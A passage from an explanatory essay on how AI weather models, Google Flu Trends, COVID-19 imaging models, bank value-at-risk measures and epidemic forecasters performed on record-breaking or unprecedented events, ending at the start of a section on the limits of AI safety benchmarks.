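The training data still contained pressures just as low in the large winter storms of the middle latitudes, but these didn't help. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, whereas a winter storm draws on the temperature contrast between warm and cold air, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Copies trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast that all 13 Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for three of them did about as well as copies trained on everything.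 Their weaker results on the other ten may be due to having fewer strong storms to learn from.

The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 was a natural version of this experiment. Its rainfall was unprecedented there, yet GraphCast forecast it well, as Zhang, Fischer and colleagues note in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute such successes to what they call translocation, in which a model forecasts a storm that is unprecedented in one region by using what it learned from similar storms elsewhere. They distinguish this from extrapolation, which would mean learning about strong storms from weaker ones.

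### The records of 2020

Tests on single storms can mislead, because researchers may happen to pick storms that a model forecasts unusually well or badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected every record set in one year over land outside Antarctica. They divided the land into 244,450 grid cells and, for each cell and calendar month, found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any later value beyond those limits counted as a record, so a mild January day could be a heat record if it was the cell's warmest January reading.

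In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one place at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands of them. Even so, heat records were only about one in 1,100 of the cases they could have tested, too few to have much effect on an average score.

Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast and two Chinese AI models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES at most forecast lengths, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every forecast length, with the largest lead in forecasts for the next few days. HRES also did better on records in 2018, when conditions in the tropical Pacific were different.

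The AI models also forecast too few records and made them too mild. The further a temperature went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated it, in an almost linear relationship. HRES had a much smaller bias. Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models' behavior to an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in the training data, and concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

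### The forecaster's dilemma

The growing error is weaker evidence than it looks, because even the best possible forecaster would produce the same pattern. Suppose tomorrow's departure from normal temperature is Y = S + N, where the forecaster knows S exactly but knows nothing about N's value. S and N are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single forecast is S, since N is zero on average.

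Now select only the days on which Y turned out to be 4. A total that high usually means that both parts were high, and since they vary equally, each contributes half on average:

E[S | Y = 4] = 4 × Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(N)) = 4 × 1/2 = 2.

So the perfect forecast averages 2 on days when the outcome is 4, and 3 on days when the outcome is 6. The shortfall grows linearly with the outcome, even though the forecast has no upper limit and its average error over all days is zero. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for a forecaster with given information, raising the threshold for what counts as extreme never reduces the expected shortfall.

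Statisticians call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. If judges look only at days that turned out to be extreme, a forecaster can score better by exaggerating. The table compares the average squared errors in the example for the honest forecast, double that forecast, and S plus random noise of the right size, as in a realistic single simulation.

| Forecast | All days | Days when the outcome was 4 |
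|---|---|---|
| Honest average, S | 1 | 4.5 |
| Exaggerated, 2S | 2 | 2 |
| One realistic simulation, S plus new noise | 2 | 5.5 |

Developers trained the AI models in Zhang's comparison to minimise average error, which pushes a model towards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that comparing these models with HRES was unfair, because HRES is a single simulation, which does not shrink towards the average and so looks better on record days.

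The last row of the table complicates that argument, because a realistic simulation with the same information as the honest forecaster has the same average shortfall on extreme days and a larger squared error. The dilemma can explain why the AI models' errors grew with the size of the record, but not, by itself, why HRES did better on the same records. HRES must have had better information, exaggerated its highs, or benefited from the data used to check it. It plausibly had better information for the first few days, since its grid spacing is about 9 kilometres and the AI models' is about 28.

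Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this dilemma in several ways. They reported errors for all weather as well as for records. They also measured precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that a model forecast. A model that exaggerates gains recall but loses precision. HRES had higher precision at the same recall. Finally, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES was still more accurate, though the sample was much smaller. These checks make it unlikely that selection alone produced the result.

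### Scores that exaggeration cannot improve

A fairer way to judge forecasts of rare events is to ask for a probability and score it every day, including days when the event doesn't occur. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance of a record is 10 per cent. A forecaster who says 10 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. One who says 50 per cent has a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. On record days alone, the 50 per cent forecast has the lower penalty, 0.25 against 0.81, but over all days the 10 per cent forecast has the lower average. The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by reporting anything other than the true probability.

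The Brier score ignores how far a temperature goes beyond the record. To include that, researchers use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz, taken over all z above the old record.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, x is the temperature that occurred, and 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 when x is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The score in effect adds up the Brier scores for every temperature above the record. A false alarm worsens the score because the forecast gave probability to temperatures above the record on a day when the temperature stayed below it.

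Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied this score to the same three AI models and HRES for 2020. They first used a statistical method to turn each single forecast into a set of probabilities, based on what weather tended to follow forecasts of that size. This doesn't penalize a model that always damps its peaks, because the probabilities reflect that 39 degrees often follows its forecast of 36. GraphCast then beat HRES on monthly records for temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall at every forecast length they tested, which shows that the damped forecasts contained useful information about records.

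That measures a model's potential, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year they scored. Someone using the model in real time could fit it only to earlier years. In the same paper, they summarise a parallel test on 2022 in which all the models started from the same data. HRES was best at short range but not consistently better at longer ranges.

### Forecasting many possible outcomes

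Newer AI models generate an ensemble of several dozen different forecasts, and the share that break a record is the estimated probability of that record being broken. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts works the same way, so the two kinds can be compared directly. Two studies from October 2026 made that comparison for 2022.

Wessel and colleagues tested two Google DeepMind ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on heat over land. In forecasts three days ahead, their Brier scores for record heat were 24 and 21 per cent better than the physics ensemble's. Weather services usually correct a physics ensemble's known biases before publishing a forecast, but a standard correction improved the physics ensemble's score by only 14 per cent. Depending on the forecast length, 39 to 45 per cent of records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with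 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

During the European heatwave of July 2022, the physics-based forecasts for London clustered below the actual temperature. Even 12 hours ahead, all 50 were too low. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value.

Wessel and colleagues defined these records relative to temperatures from 1979 to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. Some of the records may therefore have been less extreme than temperatures in its training data for the same place.

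Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by using records from 1979 to 2021. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble on a coarser grid and measured how far each event exceeded the old record, in units of the local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics ensemble's at the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent better at two units beyond it. One would expect this advantage to shrink if there were a hard cap on the values the AI models could forecast.

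But only 28 combinations of place and time reached that depth, and several may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain also came from days without a record. The physics ensemble predicted such deep heat records over eight times too often, and the AI ensembles scored well largely by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 did about 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, since people stop responding to warnings that keep proving wrong, but it is weak evidence that the model can forecast an unprecedented heatwave.

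The evidence for cold is stronger in this respect, with 203 cases at the same depth. On those cases, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted error two days ahead was about half the physics ensemble's. All four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble both on the cold extremes that occurred and in the overall score.

Wind was harder for the AI models to forecast. At the threshold of the old record, three of the four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble at every forecast length, by 16 to 19 per cent at two days. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29 per cent worse. For the winds furthest above the old record, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat the physics ensemble ten days ahead. WeatherNext 2 was nearly 5 per cent worse and forecast such winds more than five times too often, whereas a cap on its forecasts would have produced too few.

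### Which dataset counts as the truth

Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather, such as ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. The operational analysis is the estimate of current conditions from which each HRES forecast starts. It uses a newer physics-based model and a finer grid than ERA5, and the two differ most over mountains, along coasts and in the tropics.

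The choice of reconstruction, ERA5 or the operational analysis, makes little difference for describing ordinary weather but a large difference for records. In Wessel's data for 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and the operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 had the same time and place in both.

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 and checked HRES against the operational analysis. This is standard practice because it avoids penalizing a model for the quirks of a dataset it did not start from. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead checked both kinds of model against ERA5, and then both against the operational analysis. The table gives the models' typical errors (root mean square) in two-day forecasts of records set in 2020, according to ERA5.

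| Record type | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against operational analysis | GraphCast, against operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (metres per second) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold, each model wins against the dataset it is most closely related to. The heat result also reversed in this way when they selected only cases where both models had forecast a record, so the forecaster's dilemma is not responsible. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records whichever dataset they used. Zhang's finding therefore looks fragile for temperature and considerably sturdier for wind. (The rerun used a coarser grid, so it does not reproduce the original study exactly.)

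The AI ensembles' advantage on heat also depends on which dataset serves as the truth. Developers had fine-tuned both of the AI models Wessel tested on the operational analysis, and both clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against it. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and at some hours the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the reverse pattern in three of their four AI ensembles, which were trained only on ERA5. When scored against the operational analysis, these generally lost their advantage near the old heat record, though they mostly regained it for records broken by a wider margin.

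Weather stations avoid this problem because they measure temperature directly. At 5,778 stations, Wessel's two AI ensembles again beat the physics ensemble on record heat, by 7 and 10 per cent three days ahead and by 16 and 19 per cent twelve hours later. This is the best evidence that the advantage is real. But about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics ensemble. Both kinds of model will miss some of what happens at a single thermometer because they forecast for cells tens of kilometres wide.

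### Tropical cyclones in 2026

Temperature is the easiest case for these models because it varies smoothly, whereas a cyclone's strongest winds cover a small area and change quickly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compared AI ensembles with the physics ensemble on 178 cyclones. For the 2025 season, the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the physics ensemble in about 90 per cent of the 41 storms with enough data to score, and GenCast did so in 78 per cent. Both AI models also located the strongest winds better, but they underestimated the speed of those winds for much of the forecast, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference.

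The paths of cyclones depend mostly on the large-scale winds that carry them. Those winds are rarely unusual even when the storm is, so AI models have many examples to learn from. Extreme storms differ from ordinary ones in their intensity. Messori and colleagues found across the published literature that AI models forecast paths better than intensity. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, for example, three AI models matched an American physics-based model on the path but underestimated the storm's strength.

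An AI model can represent cyclone structure well and still forecast winds that are too weak, because ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds and a model that reproduces it perfectly will do the same. In the 2025 test, the AI ensembles also kept the relation between wind and pressure nearly intact, with correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. Results on cyclone paths vary too. TCBench, another 2026 test, with different models and seasons, found that an American physics-based ensemble forecast paths better than the AI ensembles it evaluated.

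Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models still do better than AI models on record-breaking events, though they noted that the evidence was narrow. Their formal review excluded preprints, including the two October studies of ensembles. For record heat, I give those two studies more weight than the review's general conclusion, because they score probabilities on all days and one of them checks the result against thermometer readings. For the strength of winds and cyclones, most of the newer evidence supports the review's conclusion.

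### A local record and an event that is new everywhere

In July 2022 the temperature in the United Kingdom reached 40°C for the first time. Many other countries had already had such days, and an AI weather model learns from the whole globe at once, so a local record can lie well within the range of its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point about their own results, and add that a state of the atmosphere unlike the training data need not break any record. Success on local records shows that a model can apply what it learned in one place or season to another, but not that it can forecast something that has never happened anywhere.

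Sun's experiment is the only one of these tests that deliberately created such an event, by removing strong tropical cyclones anywhere in the world from the training data. Sun and colleagues chose the 20 test storms because they were strong, which raises the forecaster's dilemma. But they tested every copy of FourCastNet on the same storms, so this selection cannot explain why the copies trained on strong cyclones forecast them far better.

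The experiment is also limited to one fairly old model and one type of storm, and newer ensembles may do better. Some evidence suggests this for rainfall. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* reports that a storm generator trained without the most extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey, still produced storms in the withheld range. However, generating a plausible storm is easier than forecasting a particular one. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they say retraining without extremes is one way to look for them.

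AI weather models are more likely to forecast unprecedented extremes correctly if they have learned physical laws, which would still hold for a stronger storm, rather than only regularities in the weather since 1979. The evidence that they have learned such laws is mixed. Newer ensembles preserve the relation between wind and pressure, but even the copies of FourCastNet that had trained on every storm broke a basic balance of forces near the centre of a cyclone. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI weather models mostly lack the butterfly effect, the very fast growth of tiny disturbances that eventually spoils any forecast of the real atmosphere. They also trained a network to run the weather backwards with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, which friction and mixing should make practically impossible.

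Their explanation is that the training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the network learns how those motions typically affect large-scale weather without calculating the motions themselves. This makes ordinary forecasts more accurate. A version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for a version with one-hour steps, which behaves more like the real atmosphere. If a storm were strong enough to change how the small motions affect the large ones, a typical effect learned from weaker weather might no longer apply. Nobody has tested this directly yet, but the possibility is a reason not to treat accuracy on ordinary days as proof that a model has learned the physics.

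This is a reason for forecasting centres to keep both AI and physics-based models, and Zhang and colleagues recommend running them side by side. In their study, the three AI models tended to make mistakes on the same records, perhaps because they had learned from the same data, so agreement among them is less reassuring than it appears. AI models also still depend on physics-based models, which, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out, help to produce the data on which most AI models train and the starting conditions for their forecasts.

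## How did data-driven models fare when a pandemic or financial crisis broke with the past?

Unlike a record heatwave, which follows the same laws of physics as ordinary weather, a pandemic or banking crisis changes how people behave. They search for different words, stay at home or sell whatever they can, and a model fitted to their earlier behaviour can go wrong within days. But some models failed in these emergencies because their developers had made mistakes that would have caused failure in any year, so those cases are weak evidence about the limits of historical data.

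### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate influenza levels in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, already collected reports from doctors but published them with a delay of one to two weeks. Google could count searches within about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain how they built it. They took weekly counts of the 50 million most common queries and tested each query separately against the CDC's figures for nine regions. They then added up the 45 best, because that number worked best on held-out data. With P as the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and Q as the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, the model was

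logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The model had two coefficients, fitted to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each region). Its estimates for 42 later weeks had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The weak point of Google Flu Trends was its choice of search queries. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) called the model "part flu detector, part winter detector". If one unrelated query in a million rose and fell with the flu by chance, 50 million candidates would include 50 such queries, more than the 45 the model used. Searches about high school basketball reached the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. The 45 chosen queries all concerned illness, but the team fitted the model only to weeks in the flu season because the CDC had no figures for the rest of the year.

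In spring 2009, a new H1N1 influenza virus reached the United States out of season. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) measured the wave by adding up the percentage points by which flu-like illness exceeded its seasonal baseline each week. The national total was 10.3 based on doctors' reports and 0.3 based on Google's estimates. In New York City, which had its worst epidemic of the decade, the totals were 55.5 and 1.3.

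Yet the correlation remained high, with an R² (its square) of 0.91 nationally during the wave that Google missed. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of the size of the movements. If a model's estimate is a + bX, where X is the true level, the correlation is exactly 1 for any positive b. In New York City, b was about 0.05, so Google's estimate rose by about one point for every 20 points in the hospital reports.

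*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, found a correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave. It left out the two weeks of heaviest news coverage, when doctor visits spiked, and this probably explains most of the difference from Olson's figure. It also found that the queries that failed were those about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, which made up nearly half the search volume in the model. In earlier winters, searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of flu" had both tracked the illness closely. In 2009 searches for "symptoms of flu" still did, but those for "symptoms of bronchitis" fell far short. As with the bird classifiers that go by shape and by background, the old data gave no reason to prefer either query.

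The new virus caused this failure by arriving in spring and changing what sick people searched for, though the method had already made the model vulnerable. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that a pandemic might change search behaviour, but they described a surge of searches from worried healthy people, which would have pushed the estimates up instead of down.

Google refitted the model in September 2009 using data from the first wave, and these few months of data on the new virus corrected most of its error. The new version's estimates had a correlation of 0.985 with the CDC's figures in the second wave, although its training data included the first six weeks of that wave. It captured about three quarters of the wave's excess illness nationally but put New York City's peak three weeks too early.

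The refitted model then erred in the other direction, overestimating ordinary flu. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the 2012–13 season it overestimated excess illness by a factor of 2.7. News coverage may have contributed, but Lazer's team thought that changes to Google's own search engine more likely explained errors that lasted two years. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could produce more flu searches without more flu. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the model's 45 queries. If the explanation is right, Goodhart's law does not quite apply, since nobody was trying to change the flu estimate.

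Poor maintenance let the errors persist. One week's error predicted the next week's, so a routine statistical correction would have removed much of it. A simple projection from old CDC reports had an average error 36 per cent smaller than Google's, and combining the two sources made it 52 per cent smaller than Google's, so the searches contained information that the doctors' reports lacked. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

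### Diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images

Hundreds of teams responded to COVID-19 by training models to recognise it in chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) searched for all such work from January to early October 2020 for their review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. They found 415 relevant studies, of which 62 documented their methods well enough for a full review. None of the 62 produced a model fit for clinical use.

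The 2020 preprint by Roberts and colleagues covers 61 of these studies and lists reported accuracies between 88 and 99 per cent for X-ray models. But 16 of the 61 studies took their comparison images from a collection of pneumonia cases in children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A model can score almost perfectly on such data by telling children from adults, and it would then diagnose everyone in an adult hospital ward with COVID-19.

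Other teams used what the reviewers call Frankenstein datasets, which were assembled from existing collections and released under a new name. Developers who combined these datasets could unknowingly test a model on images it had trained on. Only 13 of the 61 studies tested their model on data from a different source, and one of those 13 had used the same data for training.

Even a proper test on outside data may not reveal that a model relies on features unrelated to the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays owed most of their performance to such features, and that the same misleading features can also appear in the outside data.

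The models' failure had very little to do with the disease being new. Using toddlers as the comparison group would have spoiled a model of any adult lung disease, although novelty did make confirmed images scarce and urgency encouraged haste. The models were also built after the virus had appeared, so their failure doesn't show how an established model copes with a hazard missing from its training data. Roberts and colleagues judged the evidence for the models, excluding several studies from leading journals for poor documentation, and some of those models may have worked.

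### Working models in the first lockdowns

The Epic Sepsis Model, which was already in use when the pandemic began, warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 per cent in the three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21 per cent in the three weeks after. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

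Part of this increase came from a fall in the number of patients, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled routine operations. If none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the same 953 daily alerts would have come from 14 per cent of the remaining patients. The share reached 21 per cent because there were also 410 more alerts a day. Some of the patients behind those extra alerts were surely very ill, but Wong and colleagues did not measure how many of the alerts were correct. The case shows that a model can become unmanageable in an emergency, but it does not show that this one became less accurate.

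Electricity demand in France is a much cleaner case. Électricité de France forecasts it with a model that adds up separate effects for temperature, season, day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes such a model, trained on data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39 per cent in the months before the first lockdown and 4.83 per cent in the month after it began. Offices and factories had closed and every day's demand had begun to look like a Saturday's, but the model kept forecasting ordinary weekdays. The error rose because the virus and the law had changed people's behaviour, not because the data or the method was faulty. The forecast did not influence that change.

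The researchers then tried to repair the model while changing as little as possible. They kept the shape of each effect and gave it an adjustable multiplier. After each new observation, a procedure called a Kalman filter updates the multipliers:

new multiplier = old multiplier + gain × forecast error.

The gain depends on how much the filter's designers expect the multipliers to drift. A small gain works well in stable periods because it keeps the model from reacting to noise, but it also slows the model's adjustment to a sudden change. One version therefore raised the gain sharply on the day the lockdown began.

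The researchers also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week before France. They measured how the Italian model's coefficients had changed and applied the same changes, scaled up, to the French model. The table gives average errors in per cent.

| Forecast | Before lockdown | 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 16 April to 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
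| Kalman filter, no break specified | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter, break specified | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

Italy's experience was most useful at the start, when there were hardly any French data to learn from. In the first two days, the model with Italian changes had a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the original. By May it was less accurate than the original, because Italian demand was recovering faster. The Saturday model forecast poorly throughout, yet leaving it out of the combination raised the first month's error from 2.54 to 3.01 per cent. It forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much, so their errors partly cancelled.

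These repairs worked well, but Obst and colleagues developed them with access to the lockdown data, and a person had to supply the date of the break. A lockdown announced on television was easy to date, but a change that nobody had noticed would be much harder.

### Value-at-risk before and during the financial crisis

Banks faced a problem similar to the French one in 2007. Their main measure of trading risk was value-at-risk, which for a one-day horizon and a 1 per cent level is the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Banks most often compute it by historical simulation. They take their present holdings, work out what these would have gained or lost on each day of a past window, and sort the results. If the window is three years, or about 750 trading days, value-at-risk is close to the loss on the eighth-worst day.

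A loss limit calculated from a window of calm days will be low. Suppose daily results follow a bell curve and the limit is set at 2.33 standard deviations, so that losses exceed it on 1 per cent of days. If the typical size of the results suddenly triples, the same limit is only 0.78 standard deviations, and losses will exceed it on about 22 per cent of days. The limit rises only as bad days accumulate in the window.

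O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, obtained confidential daily figures from five large American banks, whose data windows ranged from one to five years. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded the banks' value-at-risk (VaR) limits, partly because reported trading revenue included fees that hid some losses. The limits were roughly twice as large as they needed to be. After June 2007, losses exceeded the limits too often at all five banks, and the breaches came in clusters. Over the whole period, though, four of the five banks had breach rates statistically consistent with the promised 1 per cent. A regulator who checked only the long-run average would have approved a measure that was too cautious for years and then failed in the crisis. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, also found the internal estimates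 of seven large international banks very inaccurate.

The severity of the crisis was new to these banks' data, but their slow response to it was avoidable. O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' figures with those from GARCH, a family of models dating from the 1980s in which recent shocks raise the estimate of tomorrow's risk. A simple version with illustrative numbers is

tomorrow's variance = 0.05 + 0.10 × (today's result)² + 0.85 × today's variance.

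If the variance in the GARCH model is 1 and the bank loses 4, the next day's variance is 0.05 + 1.60 + 0.85 = 2.5, and the loss limit rises by 58 per cent. In historical simulation, the same loss would only move the limit from about the eighth-worst day to what had been the seventh-worst. GARCH models fitted to the banks' own past results had fewer breaches in the crisis, and the breaches did not cluster. The weakness of the banks' models was known before 2007. A study of six American banks had found the same clustering of breaches after Russia's default in August 1998.

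Although GARCH was the better method, losses still exceeded its limits too often during the crisis, and the limits overreacted to single bad days. A related model underestimated the average size of losses beyond the limit during the crisis, when a bank would most want that estimate. GARCH also cannot show which holdings the risk comes from, and some of the banks' own measures predicted the next day's volatility better.

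Banks' value-at-risk estimates rose together during the crisis, which O'Brien and Szerszen attribute mainly to the estimates all being slow to adjust, rather than to a simultaneous reaction to the market. These data therefore show little sign that value-at-risk made the crisis worse, as some economists have suggested, through rising limits that forced banks to sell at the same time. The models failed again in March 2020. Zanders' *Challenges with VaR models in a turbulent market* reports that breaches were so common that the Federal Reserve disregarded those between 6 and 27 March.

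### How safe securities came from risky mortgages

Value-at-risk measures responded too slowly to a crisis that had already begun. The ratings of mortgage securities had gone wrong earlier, in how they accounted for the possibility of mortgages defaulting together. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and sells claims on them in slices, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. *Find the Mistake*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, discusses a pool of 100 mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default. The tenth tranche fails if ten or more mortgages default. If defaults are independent, this has a 2.82 per cent chance of happening, so the tranche is safer than any single mortgage in the pool.

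The twentieth tranche fails only if 20 or more mortgages default, and if defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in ten million. If instead each mortgage has a 2 per cent chance of default in nine years out of ten, and a 32 per cent chance in the tenth, when house prices fall everywhere, the average is still 5 per cent. But in the bad year about 32 mortgages will default, so the twentieth tranche fails almost every time. Its overall chance of failure is therefore about 10 per cent, twice that of the average mortgage in the pool.

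Real rating models allowed for some correlation, but the ratings depended heavily on estimating it correctly. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) showed that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and correlation, and that the CDO structure magnifies mistakes about the underlying loans. In the example, even with independent defaults, doubling each mortgage's chance of default from 5 to 10 per cent raises the twentieth tranche's chance of failure from one in ten million to about one in 500, an increase of nearly 20,000 times.

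Researchers still dispute how much of this was due to bad modelling. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) name reliance on models that did not capture economy-wide correlation as one of the main causes, though they describe their evidence as anecdotal. They give less weight to "rating shopping", in which issuers look for the most generous agency, because two or three agencies had rated more than 80 per cent of the tranches. Griffin and Tang list other proposed explanations, including lax lending, fraud and coding errors. At least one agency also gave top ratings well beyond what its own standard model supported, which a better model would not have prevented.

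A general fall in house prices was imaginable, since the United States had been through one in the 1930s, but this one struck a new kind of security, built from loans of declining quality. People's reactions to the models probably mattered more here than in the other cases. Lenders who planned to sell their loans had good reason to care about the facts that entered a rating model, such as a borrower's credit score, but much less reason to care about anything else they knew about the borrower. Past default rates would then understate the risk of newer loans with the same scores.

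### AI and the next epidemic

In *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes*, Liu, Ni and Wang (2025) trained a model called CAPE on records of many past outbreaks to avoid the dependence on one disease that made Flu Trends fragile. Epidemiologists often divide a population into compartments, such as people who can still catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered, and calculate how quickly people move between them. CAPE learns patterns of this movement and represents each outbreak as a mixture of them. The researchers hope that a new disease will follow a recognisable mixture even if its symptoms are new.

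On a benchmark of 17 diseases, CAPE did significantly better than competing methods at zero-shot forecasting, or forecasting a series without further training on it. This is encouraging, but a zero-shot test can still include diseases that the model saw in earlier training. For example, a model can forecast measles zero-shot in one city after training on measles data from a hundred others.

There is also evidence for foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on many kinds of time series. In *EpiCastBench* (2026), they outperformed the other methods across varied epidemic datasets and forecast lengths. However, *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026), which compares 17 models, describes the role of foundation models in epidemic forecasts used in practice as still unclear. The research team's own system, which combines several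 expert models, performed best on flu-like illness.

These benchmarks can show that a model has learned much about how outbreaks usually develop, but it is harder to establish from them how it would perform in the first weeks of a new pandemic. *EpiCastBench* includes several COVID-19 series, but COVID-19 has been in public datasets since 2020, so a good score on it today is weak evidence of what a model would have forecast in January 2020. A stricter test would train a model only on data from before 2020, then give it the COVID-19 case counts week by week as officials first published them, with their gaps and delays. Even then, the early counts would leave the eventual peak uncertain, as in the two epidemics with the same early growth and very different peaks. Experience of other diseases could narrow the range of likely peaks, but the responses of governments and the public would add further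 uncertainty.

Detecting an unknown pathogen is a different task from forecasting its spread. One approach compares genetic material from patients or sewage with known genomes, and can detect a new virus if it has known relatives. The virus that causes COVID-19, for example, shares about 80 per cent of its genome with the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. Another approach looks for any genetic sequence that is rapidly becoming more common. It doesn't require a known relative, but the pathogen must already be common enough to measure. To test an AI detector on something new to it, researchers would have to remove a whole family of viruses from the training data, much as Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones. They would also have to count false alarms as well as detections. If they removed only one strain, the detector could recognise it just by its resemblance to close relatives still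 in the data.

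## Can safety tests find dangers that nobody has listed?

Unlike a weather model or a bank's loss limit, a general-purpose language model can do harm even when it performs well. It can answer a dangerous request, or carry out a permitted task in a way nobody wanted. Developers look for such behaviour with safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests they can run on many models.

To make a safety benchmark, researchers choose a danger, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, and write prompts that invite it. They run the model on every prompt, and a person or another model marks each reply as harmful or harmless. The score is usually the share of harmful replies, or of refusals. The benchmark covers only the dangers its makers chose, so a model that refuses every request for help building a weapon may still do something dangerous that none of the prompts invites.

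### A review of 210 benchmarks

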